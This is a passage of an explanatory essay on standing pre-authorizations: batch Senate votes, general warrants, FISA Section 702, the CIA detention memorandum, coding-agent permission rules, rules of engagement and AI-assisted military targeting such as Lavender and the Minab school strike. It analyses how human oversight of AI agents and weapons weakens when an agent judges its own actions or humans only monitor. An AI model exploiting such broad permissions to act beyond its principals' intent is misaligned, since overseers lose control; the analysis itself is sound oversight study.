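The main argument for the change is that it saves the Senate time for other work. Two hours of debate on each of the 107 nominees would have taken 214 hours, more than five working weeks. Republicans also complained that the minority was using a right meant for contested nominees to slow down all of them. Committees had already considered the nominees, so the group vote was not the only check on them. Cigna's patients and the students on the DHS list had no comparable hearing.

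Democrats answered that many of the nominees were unfit and that separate votes were the only leverage they had. Under the new procedure, a senator who objects to one ambassador among 107 nominees must either vote against all of them or accept that one. The public also learns less from the vote, since 51 votes for the group do not show how many senators would have supported any particular nominee.

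The Senate could have limited the right to a separate vote instead of removing it, but the effect would have depended heavily on the limit. If each senator could pull two nominees from the group, the 47 who voted against the October group could have forced separate votes on 94 of its 107 nominees. If each request needed five senators, and each senator could join only one, they could have forced nine separate votes.

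## Standing pre-authorization: approving actions before they arise

Someone who signs a standing pre-authorization approves a description of actions, and other people or machines later decide what fits it. The signer can't look up the individual actions beforehand because nobody has proposed them yet, whereas a senator who votes on 107 nominees at once can still look up any one of them before voting.

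### The parts of a standing permission

A careful standing permission has six parts. The building firm's owner might write one for her bookkeeper like this.

| Part | The owner's rule | If she leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Pay the firm's five regular suppliers | The bookkeeper may pay anyone |
| Conditions | Each invoice is under $500 and matches a delivery | Bills can be any size, for goods that never came |
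| Judge | The bookkeeper compares the invoice with the delivery note | Whoever sends an invoice gets paid |
| Limit on use | At most 20 invoices a month | The number of payments has no ceiling |
| End date | December 31 | The rule outlasts her reasons for it |
| Revocation | She can cancel it at any time | She can't stop the payments after finding a problem |

Three of these parts together set the most she can lose. Twenty invoices a month at just under $500 each come to almost $120,000 over a year. If she drops the limit of 20, only the bank balance caps the loss, because a supplier could split a $40,000 bill into 81 invoices of about $494, each of which would still meet the $500 condition.

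A permission usually loses its limits one at a time. Suppose the owner drops the limit of 20 during a busy month in March. In May a good supplier sends a bill for $900, so she stops setting a maximum. In August she lets the bookkeeper add new suppliers, and in December she doesn't get around to setting a new end date. Each change fixes a real inconvenience, and none of them feels like giving up control of the money. By the following January, the bookkeeper may pay anyone any amount until the owner objects. If she then goes on vacation and can't be reached, the rule works like the book of blank checks.

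The easiest part of a standing pre-authorization to overlook is who judges whether an action meets its conditions. Even under a rule that sounds strict, such as "Pay all valid invoices," the person who decides which invoices are valid has most of the power. When an AI agent decides whether its own action meets the conditions, it is in effect approving that action itself.

### Consenting to a description

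An owner who reads all sixty lines of a payment list can find a forged invoice on it, but when she pre-authorizes payments in January, she can't check for a forgery that someone will send in April. A forged $450 invoice in a regular supplier's name may well fit the description of payments she approved.

Extra signatures on the rule don't solve this, since all the signers read the same description. They may also interpret it differently. Two officials could sign a rule that lets an agent "suspend accounts that pose a security risk" while one is thinking of hacked accounts and the other of employees who talk to reporters. A list of names would have exposed the disagreement, which they might otherwise discover only after the agent has suspended someone.

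Deciding in advance has advantages. A business owner may set fairer payment terms ahead of time than while an angry supplier is on the phone. Officials can publish a rule and apply it to everyone alike. A security program that disconnects an infected computer has to act within seconds, so it can't wait for approval, and armed forces issue rules of engagement, their advance orders on the use of force, partly for the same reason. A standing rule works best when only a few facts matter and someone can check them reliably at the moment of action.

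### General warrants

British judges faced this problem in the 1760s. In 1763 Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, signed a warrant to arrest the authors, printers and publishers of issue 45 of *The North Briton*, a paper that attacked the king's ministers. The warrant named no one, so his messengers worked out for themselves who these people were. They arrested 49, including Dryden Leach, a printer who had not printed the issue. Leach sued, and his case reached Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, in 1765. Mansfield objected to letting the officers decide whom to arrest, saying that "the magistrate ought to judge."

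*Entick v Carrington*, decided the same year, concerned a somewhat narrower warrant. Halifax had named the writer John Entick but told the messengers to take his books and papers without specifying which. Nathan Carrington and three other messengers spent four hours searching Entick's house. The government argued that secretaries of state had long issued such warrants and needed them against seditious writing. Lord Camden ruled for Entick, mainly because he could find no law that gave Halifax the power. He also objected that the messengers had taken a man's most private papers before any court had found him guilty of wrongdoing.

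In the American colonies, customs officers held writs of assistance, which let them search any house for smuggled goods. The Boston lawyer James Otis challenged the writs in 1761 and lost, but his complaints match several limits that a standing permission can lack. The writs applied everywhere and lasted until six months after the king's death. Deputies could use them too, and officers never had to report back to a court. Otis told of an officer named Ware who, after a judge called him in for breaking the Sabbath laws, used his writ to search the judge's house from top to bottom.

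The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, prohibits warrants of this kind. A warrant needs probable cause, meaning good grounds for suspicion, and must specifically describe "the place to be searched, and the persons or things to be seized." A judge considers the search of that particular place before officers carry it out.

American courts have relaxed the demand where individual suspicion makes little sense. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that housing inspectors need a warrant when a resident refuses to let them in, but it allowed judges to issue one based on the age or condition of buildings in an area, without evidence about the particular home. Inspectors usually can't see faulty wiring from the street, and they look for the same defects in every house. The case for a general permission is much weaker when officers choose whom to search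 and what to read.

### Section 702: a court approves the rules

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a standing permission on a very large scale. Congress enacted it in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each person.

According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court one or more certifications each year. These describe the kinds of intelligence the agencies want and come with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the information. If the court finds that the package complies with the law and the Fourth Amendment, it approves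 the certifications for up to a year.

Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI then choose the targets. For each phone number or email address, they must record why they believe the user is a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have or receive foreign intelligence. Justice Department lawyers later review the NSA's choices, and the court can restrict or end the program if it is dissatisfied.

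ODNI estimates that the program had 349,823 targets in 2025, up 20 percent from 291,824 the year before. The estimate may count some people more than once, because an address counts as a separate target until the agencies link it to a known person. In 2025, the parts of FISA that require an individual court order covered about 606 targets. The court therefore approved a few sets of rules, rather than individual orders, for the great majority of the people under surveillance.

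The court's review can still lead to changes in the rules. In February 2025 the court refused a new certification on drug trafficking because the rules for the NSA and the CIA did not explicitly include the stricter standard for information about Americans. The government changed the rules, and the court approved them in April. Judges can find a flaw like this, which affects everyone the rules cover, but they have no comparable opportunity to notice that an analyst has picked the wrong person.

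Section 702 also shows that approvals can outlast the law that allowed them. Congress gave the law an expiration date, and it lapsed on June 12, 2026. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they expire. According to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, the court approved the latest certifications on March 17, 2026, so collection can continue for nine months after the lapse. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

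Congress had not renewed the law by early December 2026. The House voted 235 to 191 in April to extend it to 2029, but in June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Senator Mark Warner, who supports renewal, said the only way to pass it before the new Congress was to attach it to a larger bill. Opponents worried that the larger bill would be the annual defense bill, making renewal another package vote.

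#### The case for and against

The first argument for approving rules instead of targets is volume. If every target in 2025 had needed a court order, the government would have had to file about 1,400 applications per working day. Many of the targets might also fail the probable cause test, since a foreigner can have useful information without working for a foreign power. Finally, the targets are foreigners abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect.

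The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, Michigan Public (2026) reported. That figure measures how much officials use the program, not how much they would have learned by other means. But some of the program's critics also value it. When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, split over changes in 2023, the two dissenters noted that no member wanted Congress to let the program lapse, according to CyberScoop.

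The main objection is that the agencies also collect targets' conversations with Americans, which the FBI and others can later search for a particular American's messages without a warrant. In 2023 the board's majority recommended requiring court approval before officials read messages found this way. PBS's *A key U.S. government surveillance tool should face new limits* (2023) reported that Biden administration officials warned this could delay urgent terrorism and espionage investigations. But the majority said the government had offered little to justify nearly five million FBI searches between 2019 and 2022, according to excerpts from the board's report published by the Brennan Center.

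The FBI has since sharply reduced its searches about Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports 119,383 in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. These figures leave out repeated searches for the same term, so they aren't comparable with the five million. The government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 98.9 percent of the searches officials reviewed were compliant.

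Such a figure covers only logged searches. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of a secret court ruling that criticized agencies for using filtering tools to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search. The article is a commentary hostile to the program, and the ruling is still secret. If the reports are right, the agencies were deciding for themselves what counted as a search, which kept some searches out of the audits.

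A warrant requirement for these searches would keep the standing permission for collection but add an individual decision before officials read a particular American's messages. An individual decision is reasonable at that point because the reasons to refuse concern one person, such as a journalist whose only link to a target is an interview. The requirement would not protect foreigners, whose messages officials could still read under the general rules.

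Section 702 has no cap on the number of targets. Until now, analysts' time has partly limited the number, since someone has to write an explanation for each target. In November 2026, more than two dozen groups wrote to congressional leaders that AI makes it cheaper to compile and analyze Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. If AI agents could also choose targets and draft the explanations, the same legal permission could cover many times more people without any change in its wording.

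### The CIA memorandum of September 2001

On September 17, 2001, six days after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush signed a secret memorandum allowing the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a "continuing, serious threat of violence or death" to Americans or were planning terrorist activities. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later studied how the CIA used this authority and released a declassified summary of its findings in 2014.

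Before Bush's memorandum, the CIA had only limited authority to detain named people while they awaited criminal charges. The memorandum replaced the names with a description and let the agency decide who fit it, what evidence was enough and how long to hold someone.

The committee counted 119 detainees and concluded that at least 26 of them had not met the memorandum's standard. One was a man with an intellectual disability, whom the CIA held to put pressure on a member of his family. In December 2003, CIA officers in one country told headquarters that they were "holding a number of detainees about whom we know very little." The memorandum limited whom the CIA could detain, but the CIA itself decided who met the standard, and nobody outside the agency regularly checked those decisions.

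The CIA also came to use the permission to support interrogation, which the memorandum did not mention. CIA plans from November 2001 assumed that the agency's detention sites would meet US standards for prisoners of war, but by August 2002 its interrogators were waterboarding a detainee named Abu Zubaydah.

Justice Department lawyers had approved the technique that month, so the interrogations did not rest on the memorandum alone. But the lawyers were judging whether the methods were legal, using facts the CIA gave them. It is less clear whether the president agreed to the methods. The committee found no CIA record of anyone briefing Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006. By then, interrogators had used them on 38 of the 39 detainees known to have undergone them. Bush wrote in his memoir that he had reviewed and approved the techniques in 2002.

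The CIA admitted wrongly detaining some people but disputed many of the committee's other conclusions, and Republican members complained that the staff had interviewed none of the officials involved. These disputes mostly concern how the CIA ran the program and whether it produced useful intelligence. A permission to detain people still became the foundation for a secret interrogation program. If the memorandum had required a new decision before the CIA did more than hold detainees, Bush would have had a clear occasion to approve or refuse.

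### Standing rules in coding agents

Users of coding agents write standing permissions much less formally. In Claude Code, a user can write a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, without asking each time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026, and that this share was rising by about one percentage point a week.

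Five percent had allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent had rules that Anthropic calls "essentially equivalent in practice." These rules cover interpreters, which are programs that run code in a language such as Python. A rule allowing every command that starts with "python" restricts only the first word of the command, so the agent can write and run a Python program that deletes a folder or sends files to a stranger.

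If these figures are all shares of the same group of users, as they appear to be, only about 1.5 percent of users had written rules without making them this broad. Most people who wrote a standing permission had therefore given something close to a blanket authorization, and many probably didn't realize it. The rules also have no usage limit or end date, so a rule someone writes to finish one task still applies months later.

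Some users skip the rules altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that turns off permission checks, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Anthropic published its own figures in a post promoting a replacement for manual approval, so it had a reason to emphasize how badly the old system worked. The post also doesn't show how many of these users worked on disposable machines, where a broad permission can be sensible. Even so, the figures fit the gradual growth of permissions that Wang and colleagues described.

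Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. In this mode an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions, and the software ignores any standing rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Narrower rules still apply before the reviewer sees the action. The broad rules stay in the user's settings and take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

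### Signatures with no end date

A permission without an end date can be dangerous even when it covers only a few specific actions. Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency exchange, required two of the five members of its security council to approve important changes. Two members signed approvals in advance without realizing what they were authorizing. The signatures did not expire, and in April 2026 thieves used them to take control of the exchange. Drift put the loss at about $280 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), while the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) gives about $285 million.

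The two members had signed for particular transactions, so their approval was not a standing rule in the full sense. But it shared one weakness of a standing rule, because someone else could choose when to use it. Neither member made a decision on the day the thieves acted, yet the quorum was complete.

Crowell & Moring recommend giving approvers complete, independently verified information, raising the quorum to a majority such as three of five, and waiting 24 to 72 hours between approval and execution. A larger quorum would force an attacker to obtain one more signature, but it would not make old signatures expire. A waiting period would help only if it started when someone tried to use the approval, because one that started at signing could end long before anyone knew there was something to stop.

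## Rules of engagement and AI-assisted targeting

Armed forces write standing permissions into rules of engagement, which set when troops may use force and which decisions only commanders can make. The rules also leave some judgment to the person on the scene, and AI-assisted targeting is changing how much judgment that person exercises.

### What a soldier may do without asking

US forces abroad follow the Standing Rules of Engagement, a partly unclassified document that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005. The basic rule is that unit commanders always have the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act, such as an attack, or demonstrated hostile intent, which is a threat of imminent force. An imminent threat need not be immediate, and troops at any level may decide whether a threat is imminent, using the facts they know at the time.

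Under a standing rule of engagement, a sentry who sees a truck speeding toward a checkpoint can fire without anyone's approval. The officers who wrote the rule knew nothing about this truck, but the sentry can see it and can tell whether the driver is waving a white cloth. If the sentry fires, people have made two judgments, the officers' about this kind of threat and the sentry's about this truck.

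Mission rules cover force beyond self-defense. Commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic to carry out a mission unless a superior has restricted it or reserved the decision. The most far-reaching of these rules is a declaration that an enemy force is hostile. Troops may then attack its members on sight, even if they are doing nothing threatening. To do so, troops must identify who someone is, which is often harder to see than what the person is doing.

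Positive identification is the usual safeguard against attacking the wrong target. The rules-of-engagement card that US land forces carried into Iraq in 2003 defined it as "reasonable certainty" that a target was a legitimate military target. Soldiers who lacked that certainty had to ask the next commander up.

Staff estimate how many civilians a planned strike might kill, and estimates above set limits require approval from a higher rank. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. That July, The New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld had approved them all. His staff may have dropped the weak proposals before he saw them, or his review may have made no difference. The system depends on honest estimates, since an officer who predicts 29 deaths keeps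 the decision at a lower level.

### Approval moved earlier or lower

In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower authorized the use of nuclear weapons in air defense without a further order from him, and in 1957 he extended this advance authorization to other senior commanders. Instructions from 1959 allowed them to use nuclear weapons against an attack when there was no time for the president to decide. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, later obtained and published many of the documents.

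Eisenhower had a good reason to delegate, because if only the president could order a nuclear response, the Soviet Union could prevent one by killing him or cutting his communications. But under his instructions, the commander who wanted to act also judged whether the conditions for acting were met. In January 1961 national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a commander who faced a large Russian military action and couldn't reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative." Kennedy left the delegation in place.

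The instructions also covered cases that a president might have refused if asked about each one separately. According to documents the Archive published in 2012, the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even a conventional one. Lyndon Johnson changed this in October 1968.

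More recent presidents have moved approval up and down the chain of command. Barack Obama and Donald Trump each wrote rules for strikes on suspected terrorists outside recognized war zones.

| | Obama's guidance, 2013 | Trump's principles, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | People who posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans | Members of the groups covered, including ordinary fighters |
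| Approval | Senior officials from several agencies reviewed each nominee, and the president settled disagreements | Commanders approved strikes under a plan for each country |
| Civilians | Near certainty that the strike would not kill or injure any | The same general standard, with exceptions in some country plans |

Under the 2013 guidance, officials in Washington considered each person before a strike, whereas under the 2017 principles they mostly considered a plan and commanders decided who fit it. Supporters of the change argued that slow reviews let targets escape and that commanders knew local conditions better. Joe Biden suspended the 2017 rules when he took office and returned these decisions to the White House.

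Trump's second administration again lowered the rank required to authorize lethal force and broadened the categories of targets, according to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who spoke to Allam (2026) for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. In 2025 the administration also ended a Pentagon program that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack.

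### What the law counts as one attack

The law of war requires judgments about each "attack," so how much a single judgment can cover depends on what counts as one attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks in Article 49 as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence." The definition doesn't specify whether an act of violence is one shot, one raid or a whole day of bombing.

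Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Even after approval, someone has to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military.

Article 51(5)(a) prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. Suppose a town has a rocket depot on its northern edge and an army truck parked beside an apartment block in the south. Destroying the depot would save many soldiers and kill no civilians, while destroying the truck would achieve little and kill 30 civilians. A commander who weighed the two strikes together might find the total acceptable, just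 as the approver in the earlier example accepted five actions although one was worth −9 to her. If the commander weighs them separately, the strike on the truck is clearly excessive.

This rule concerns how a commander directs the bombardment. It doesn't prohibit an officer from signing a list of 500 separately aimed strikes, as long as the people who planned or decided on them made the required judgments about each one, though the signature doesn't show whether they did.

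States also disagree about how broadly to weigh military advantage. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the relevant advantage is the one expected from the attack as a whole, not only from isolated parts of it. This is reasonable for a diversionary strike that only makes sense as part of a larger operation, but it gives commanders a reason to define the operation broadly.

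The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the protocol's rules on precautions and area bombardment to also be customary law, which binds all three countries.

### Whether a person must judge each attack

The British organization Article 36 argues that a person must exercise judgment over each attack. Richard Moyes developed its case in papers from 2013 onward, starting from the fact that the law places duties on people and applies them to attacks. A weapon that searches a large area for days could strike many targets after a single activation. The person who activated it would know little about the place, time or circumstances of the later strikes, and so couldn't weigh the civilian harm from each.

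Someone could avoid this conclusion by calling the whole search one attack. Moyes warns that this would weaken the law, because the commander would make one very general judgment where the law expects several specific ones. Article 36 therefore calls for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, which requires predictable technology, good information about the situation and a chance to intervene in time. Human Rights Watch also campaigns for meaningful human control. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that armed forces are already bringing AI into decisions about whom to target and how to weigh expected harm to civilians.

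The main reply is that a rule a commander sets in advance is itself a human judgment. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), the military law scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher point out that people decide which autonomous weapon to use, where and when to launch it, and what it may attack. Commanders already approve actions they can't foresee in detail, as when an officer orders troops to hold a bridge without knowing whom they will shoot.

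But the officer at the bridge relies on soldiers to judge each situation, as the sentry judged the truck. An autonomous weapon removes that second human judgment. The more the facts can change after activation, the more serious this is. If a commander lets a weapon attack tanks in empty desert for an hour, little could happen that would give a reason to refuse, but if the same weapon searches a town for a month, people may flee into the area and soldiers may surrender. An advance judgment based only on a description such as "enemy vehicles" isn't specific enough, but limits on area and time can make it so.

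### Lavender and the strike rules in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza raised a related problem, even though people still formally approved the strikes. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to these officers, Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

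The sources said that about two weeks into the war, the army gave officers general approval to use Lavender's lists. Staff had checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct. After that, officers no longer had to examine why the system had chosen someone. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

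At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. A 10 percent error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. Lavender's critics often concentrate on the 20 seconds, but the general approval may matter more. A sample can show how often a system is wrong, but not which of the remaining names are mistakes. An officer who checked only that each target was male would catch a woman on the list but miss a man who shared a militant's name.

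The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The claims about short checks rest on anonymous testimony, and no outside body has been able to compare the lists with what happened to the people on them. The dispute is partly about whether officers followed the rule requiring independent examination, and the existence of a written rule doesn't show whether they did.

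The New York Times described the wider rules in December 2024, after reviewing dozens of military records and interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. On October 7, 2023, hours after the Hamas attack, Israel's military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike thousands of fighters and sites that had previously been low priorities, and to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier conflicts, officers could often approve a strike only if they expected no civilian harm, though they could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths.

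An order the next day let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. A legal scholar told the newspaper that officers might read this limit as a quota. The military removed the daily limit two days after issuing it, leaving no cap on the combined harm from strikes that each met the 20-person limit. A hundred such strikes could endanger 2,000 civilians without any officer exceeding their authority. The military acknowledged changing its rules after October 7 but said its forces had consistently used lawful methods.

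### Target selection in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, made by Palantir, combines satellite images and other intelligence for military planners. Sources told CNN's Lyngaas that Anthropic's Claude also sorted through data and flagged possible targets (*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

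US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could process before Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by March 11 the United States had hit 5,500 targets and Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer because staff can work in parallel and planners had probably prepared some targets beforehand. Still, checks can stay as careful at this pace only if total staff time grows with the number of targets.

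AI can suggest targets faster than people can check them. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* cites a speech by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that analyzes satellite imagery, who said Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. A person checking them alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. The system that US forces used in 2026 may perform differently.

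Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. But Lyngaas found that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting without explicitly limiting where they can use AI in that process. Software may have selected and ranked the sites presented to a commander before the commander approves a target. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reported that a US military spokesperson said the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. If so, investigators can't easily compare AI-assisted strikes with others.

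### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

The clearest explanation is outdated data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a site of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relying on Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, reports that satellite images had shown changes at the site for almost a decade, including walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noted some of these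 changes as early as 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The military label stayed in use for years after it became false, much as the Drift signatures stayed valid after the signers had stopped thinking about them.

The evidence about AI is less clear. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalize targets. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

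The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* summarizes a somewhat different account that three sources gave CNN. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned staff to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored the warnings for "expediency." Both accounts could be true if different programs were involved or if staff expected a more specific warning. Better software might help if nobody received a useful warning, but if staff ignored warnings, the Pentagon would need a rule that stops a target from going forward until someone has rechecked it.

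The public evidence doesn't show that an AI system put the school on the target list or ranked it as a priority. It also doesn't show who approved the strike, what that person saw, or how long they spent on it. CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, said Central Command received the investigators' findings in April, but an official said the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October, The Straits Times reported that Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been almost complete for months. *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item from 72news.ru relaying The Atlantic, said the Pentagon had still not given the causes by late November.

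Outside bodies have reached legal conclusions without the full report. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which Article 57 requires. Later, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike. The mission's findings aren't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

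In September three Democratic senators called for the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to investigate. Besides Minab, they cited a report that US forces had called off an operation to intercept a target after AI-generated falsehoods entered intelligence reports. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the senators released no independent proof of either failure.

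### From approving strikes to monitoring them

While the Minab investigation was under way, the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. It approved the new version in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg later obtained a copy, according to a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from current systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." The chapter adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

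Moving from approving strikes to monitoring them changes what happens when an officer does nothing. If a strike needs approval, an officer who is tired, distracted or absent delays it. If the officer only monitors, the strike goes ahead unless they notice a problem and intervene in time. Monitoring therefore works like a standing permission with a right to cancel, and that right is of little use when there is a new target every 86 seconds.

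The doctrine describes a possible future and does not order the removal of approval now. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law and the rules of engagement. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

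Other plans point toward more autonomy. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, but according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, it is still a concept, and a plan for setting it up is due by October 2027. The Pentagon has also fallen out with Anthropic, which insists that people should make the final decision to use force and that its technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

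Britain is also trying to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces by 2027. A drone could then find a target for a ship or an aircraft to strike. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the United States, Britain has promised human judgment without specifying how much each strike should receive.

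On September 16, witnesses told members of the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. The commission examines human rights issues and can't pass laws.

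Several senators have introduced bills that could set rules for AI-assisted targeting. Just Security compared proposals from May and June 2026 and found that nearly all of them require some form of human control, but none fully defines "meaningful human control." It also asks whether operators who must validate hundreds of AI recommendations under time pressure can exercise independent judgment. The bills don't specify how much time or information operators need, though one by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would send uncertain or unusual outputs for additional human review.

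### The case for deciding in advance

Missile defense is the clearest case for standing permission. The curve of the earth might hide a missile skimming the sea from a ship's radar until it is about 27 kilometers away. At 900 meters per second, the missile would arrive 30 seconds later. Radar operators have to identify it and the defenses have to hit it in that time, so the ship could be sunk if two officers had to discuss each missile first. If the enemy fired ten missiles together, even one click to approve each might take too long.

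The decision to shoot down incoming missiles is also easier to make in advance than most. Incoming missiles move in distinctive ways, the defenses protect a known place, and destroying a missile usually kills nobody. A captain can decide when to switch on an automatic defense, which directions it covers and which flights to exclude, and can switch it off when the danger passes. This lets the captain consider possible reasons not to fire before there are only seconds left to decide.

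US policy on autonomous weapons can allow batch approval and standing pre-authorization because it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." US officials have said that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons that can kill before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

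Critics consider "appropriate" too vague, and Lyngaas notes that the directive leaves its meaning open to interpretation. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on which weapons count as autonomous. But always requiring a person to approve each shot with a click would rule out useful defenses and might do little for civilians, because that person may have no time to think.

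During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew fired in self-defense. A British board of inquiry blamed several factors, including overly broad criteria for recognizing such missiles and weaknesses in the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The battery's crew could have held fire, but they had little time and little information that contradicted the system's classification. Narrower criteria, tested before the war, would probably have done more to prevent the shootdown than requiring the crew to confirm again.

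Design can protect civilians in the same way. Armed forces keep no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places, which work as standing refusals. A source told Bloomberg that after Minab, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. Some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person. Such a check might have flagged the school, and software can run it on 1,000 targets as easily as on ten. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would permit an AI system for using force only if testing proves that it makes no more errors than trained human operators.

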